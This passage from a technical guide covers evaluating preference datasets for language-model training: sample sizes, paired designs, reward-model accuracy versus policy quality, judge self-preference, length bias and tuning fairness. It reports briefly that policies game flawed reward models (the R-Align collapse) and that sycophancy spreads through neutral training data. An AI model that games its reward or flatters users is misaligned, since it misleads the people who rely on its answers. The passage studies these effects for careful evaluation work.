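Some prompts are easy for both policies and others are hard for both. If both policies answer the same prompts, the team can subtract one result from the other on each prompt, which removes much of this shared variation. It can also sample several responses per prompt and average the verdicts. Miller's formula then becomes

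prompts = 7.85 × (D + 2S/K) / difference²

D measures how much the gap between the two policies' true chances of winning varies from prompt to prompt. S is the random variation in a single verdict, and K is the number of responses each policy generates per prompt.

Suppose each policy's chance of winning is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, and the two policies' chances have a correlation of 0.9. Then S is 1/6 and D is 1/60.

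| Design | Prompts needed to detect 2 points | Smallest difference detectable with 805 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, one response each | 9,800 | 7.0 points |
| Same prompts, one response each | 6,900 | 5.8 points |
| Same prompts, four responses each | 2,000 | 3.1 points |
| Same prompts, ten responses each | 980 | 2.2 points |

Extra responses per prompt are most useful when the number of prompts is fixed, as on a public benchmark. A team with plenty of prompts does slightly better with new ones, since judging one response to each of 6,900 prompts costs less than judging four responses to each of 2,000.

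Measurements on real benchmarks also favour averaging. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models question by question and found that the randomness in a model's answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, a difference between two models had to reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing, which means using the same questions for both models, lowered this to 8 points, and averaging several answers as well lowered it to between 2 and 4. By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing halves the variance of the difference, which would reduce the 9,800 prompts to 4,900.

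A judge can also compare the two policies' responses directly. Detecting a 52% win rate this way takes about 4,900 judgements in total, while comparing two independent win rates takes 9,800 judgements for each. But a team with many datasets has to run many separate direct comparisons.

The formulas assume that the prompts are independent. If a test asks several questions about each passage, or repeats each question in several languages, the true error is larger. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test, was 1.34 points when calculated by passage and 0.44 when calculated by question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The paper also recommends running the whole comparison on two samples from the same model, because any clear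 difference between them comes from a fault in the test.

### What each kind of test measures

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judged win rate | How often a judge prefers the policy's response to another model's | Errors the judge doesn't notice, and any bias towards length or style |
| Length-controlled win rate | An estimate of the win rate if both responses were equally long | Other biases, such as a liking for bullet points |
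| Task benchmark | How often the policy gets questions right | Tone, clarity and anything a program can't check |
| Reward-model benchmark | How often a reward model prefers the response labelled better | How a policy trained with that reward model will behave |
| Safety test | How often the policy handles harmful requests properly | Needless refusals, unless the test includes harmless prompts that look dangerous |

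Chat tests tend to give similar rankings. Mahadik and colleagues ranked many DPO settings for Qwen3 4B on four chat tests and seven task benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.78 between pairs of chat tests but only 0.18 between pairs of task benchmarks, which cover skills as different as mathematics and physical common sense. The learning rate that gave the best task scores was five times the one that gave the best chat scores. A team should therefore decide which abilities matter before it compares datasets.

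A win rate should never be the only test, because some of the collapsed policies described earlier had win rates above 70% even though they had lost basic skills.

### Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

Testing a reward model on labelled pairs takes much less compute than training a policy with it, but the model's accuracy on those pairs only moderately predicts how good the policy will be.

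Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* with ten reward models built from Llama 3 8B, each trained with a different share of its labels flipped. They used each model in turn to represent people's true preferences and treated the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the copy's accuracy and how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it optimised for the copy's scores.

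The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 when the policy trained with reinforcement learning. Policies often turned out quite differently even when their reward models were about equally accurate. Flipped labels were the only deliberate difference between these reward models. Reward models used in practice also differ in their biases, which may make accuracy even less informative.

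Matching the test to the task didn't reliably make it better at predicting the policy's results. A reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with the policy's results on them after reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmarks can mislead because their responses come from other models, whereas in training the reward model scores only the policy's own. But when Wen and colleagues tested accuracy on the policy's own responses, the correlation rose only slightly for reinforcement learning, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for picking the best response. Judging more responses per prompt helped, even with the same annotation budget.

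In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case. They compared two reward models, Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Each then provided the reward for training a Qwen3 8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3 14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

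The written reasons suggest why. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check whether each correct choice was made for the right reasons. In one of their examples, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy that optimises for such a reward learns to write bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had bad reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3 14B's. Training on correct labels alone raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct choices with bad reasons from 40% to 47%.

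Newer benchmarks predict a reward model's performance better for some uses than for others. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give a reward model one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. They also had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from standard benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

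For reinforcement learning, the scores were mainly useful for ruling out weak reward models. Reward models scoring anywhere from 50 to 68 produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring ones produced much worse policies because they were built on a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

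Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Dividing every score by 100 leaves accuracy unchanged, but the reward may then be too weak to outweigh the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Malik and colleagues note that the spread of a reward model's scores affects how well a policy learns from it.

### When the same model labels and grades

If one model labels the training pairs and also judges the trained policy, the policy may score well just because it has learned that judge's preferences. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by training two copies of a model, each on data from a different source model, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Both source models then judged both copies.

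The leakage score measures how much GPT-4o and Gemini favor their own students when judging. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The score is the average of each judge's excess for its own student. It was 23.6% when Mistral 7B learned to imitate responses written by GPT-4o or Gemini, and 5.2% with DPO, where the two models only chose between responses.

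At an average win rate of 50%, even the smaller figure means that the labeller gives its own student about 5 points more than the other judge does, which is larger than many of the leads claimed for selection methods. The DPO figure is uncertain, however, because it is the average of 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The bias also depends on the models involved. When students imitated GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, the leakage score was close to zero.

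Choosing a different judge from the same family only partly solves the problem. Leakage from imitation was still 8.9% when the judges were closely related models, and 2.8% when they were older models from the same two companies. A team should use at least one judge from another family, preferably two. In Mahadik and colleagues' study, two judges ranked nine training settings in nearly the same order for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but disagreed for the 0.6B model.

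Judges can agree because they share a bias, so human comparisons are still useful. Three hundred of them cost $90 at AlpacaFarm's rate and give a win rate with a standard error of about 3 points.

### Longer responses

The bias that judges most often share is a preference for longer responses, and it usually enters through the training pairs. In the unfiltered Olmo 3 data, Ettinger and colleagues found that the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs labelled by model size. A policy trained on such pairs learns to write longer responses, and a judge that favours length then scores them higher.

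A length-controlled win rate tries to remove this advantage by fitting a formula that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, then setting that difference to zero. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its extra length adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Without the extra length, the log-odds would be −0.09 and the win rate 48%. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, adjusting for length lowered ordinary DPO's win rate from 16.8% to 9.4%.

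Ettinger and colleagues also corrected the training data. In the chat and multi-turn pairs, they limited the difference in length between the two responses to 100 tokens. This limit made the policy's responses much shorter but lowered its scores on mathematics tests such as AIME and MATH, where longer working helps. The researchers nearly always preferred the shorter responses when they read them, so they kept the limit.

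After reinforcement learning, the model with length control also did better on the benchmarks, and its training was more stable. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that shorter responses made better use of the 8,000 tokens that the 7B model could write in that stage. Benchmark scores from straight after DPO would have favoured the worse dataset, so a team that plans further training should also test the model after that training.

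A small team can apply this filter before paying for labels, since it knows the length of both responses before anyone judges them.

### Averages that hide losses

One benchmark can dominate an average. Ettinger and colleagues compared their older preference data with data from an updated pipeline. Over nine benchmarks, the model trained on the old data averaged 55.5 and the model trained on the new data averaged 55.4. But the new data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.3 points, and without that benchmark the averages were 58.1 for the old data and 56.4 for the new. The new data were worse for a team that cares mainly about reasoning and knowledge.

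The same happened with a dataset that combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. It beat the size-labelled pairs alone by an average of 2.8 points across nine tests, but the lead was 17.4 points on one reasoning test, BIG-Bench Hard, and averaged 1.0 point on the other eight.

Teams can check for this by recalculating the average with one benchmark left out at a time. Mahadik and colleagues instead divide each benchmark's scores by how much they vary across the policies, which stops a benchmark with large swings from dominating. But a benchmark with only small, random differences then counts as much as any other. Their choice of the best settings still depended on which benchmarks they included. When they repeatedly resampled their eleven benchmarks, the original best settings came first in only 48% to 71% of resamples, depending on model size.

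Small gains on many tests are not necessarily stronger evidence than a large gain on one, because a single lucky training run can raise many scores together. Djuhera and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on UltraMix and on the Tülu 3 data. UltraMix did better on all nine knowledge, reasoning and common-sense tests, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Luck could have raised all nine scores, since they come from the same trained policies.

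Safety is worth reporting separately because it can decline while other scores improve. For Olmo 3.1 32B, DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 42.2 to 69.7 and the MATH score from 74.4 to 86.6, but the safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. The shortfall from a perfect safety score grew by about 40%, and reinforcement learning recovered only 0.6 points. The 7B version's safety score rose slightly after DPO, from 89.5 to 89.9, so a team can't assume that a result at one model size will hold at another.

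Unwanted behaviour can change even when no training prompt concerns it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* trained policies on neutral prompts, with responses from many pairs of models. How sycophantic a policy became correlated with the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models that produced its training responses.

### How tuning can reverse the result

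Using the same training settings for every dataset sounds fair but can decide the winner. In Mahadik and colleagues' larger models, the best settings for the Olmo 3 pairs were the worst for UltraFeedback, and the reverse was also true. The study doesn't compare the two datasets' scores directly, but a made-up example shows what can happen:

| Settings | Win rate with dataset A | Win rate with dataset B |
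|---|---|---|
| Best for A | 60% | 48% |
| Best for B | 47% | 62% |

Dataset A seems 12 points better than dataset B with the first settings, but 15 points worse with the second. When each dataset has its own best settings, B leads by 2 points, which may be noise.

Settings can affect a model's results more than preference training does. For Qwen3 4B, the best and worst settings were 295 points apart on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings. DPO raised the rating by 176 points in total.

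The best training settings for a dataset may depend partly on its size. A run on the Olmo 3 pairs took 2,031 updates, while one on UltraFeedback took about 480. UltraFeedback did best with a learning rate four times as high, which may partly make up for the shorter training. Using the full dataset's settings for a small subset would put the subset at a disadvantage, because it would get fewer updates at a learning rate chosen for a longer run.

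When a team compares two policies also matters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes policies trained with two reward models, one specially trained and one off the shelf, both of which reason before they judge. The policy trained with the first peaked at 803 Elo points. By step 460 it had fallen to 501 while the other was at 542, so comparing them only at that step would have picked the wrong policy.

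Each dataset should therefore get the same number of tuning runs, rather than the same settings. New methods often get more tuning than the baseline. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) tried five values of one setting for its main method, and the AlpacaEval score ranged from 2.4 to 23.5, while the starting model scored 15.1. Extra tuning also inflates the result unless the final test uses prompts that were not used to choose the settings. If five settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score would be about 1.7 points too high on average.

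### What a report on a small dataset must state

- The number of prompts, pairs and judgements, and the total cost, including judgements on responses and pairs that the team later discarded.
- Which models wrote the responses, who labelled them and who judged the trained policy.
- The starting model, the settings tried for each dataset and how the team chose among them.
- Results for random pairs at equal size and at equal cost, and for the full dataset if there is one.
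- The number of training runs and the spread between them.
- The number of test prompts, and a 95% interval for the difference between policies.
- Win rates with and without length control, and the average length of responses before and after training.
- The score on every benchmark, including safety tests and any that got worse.
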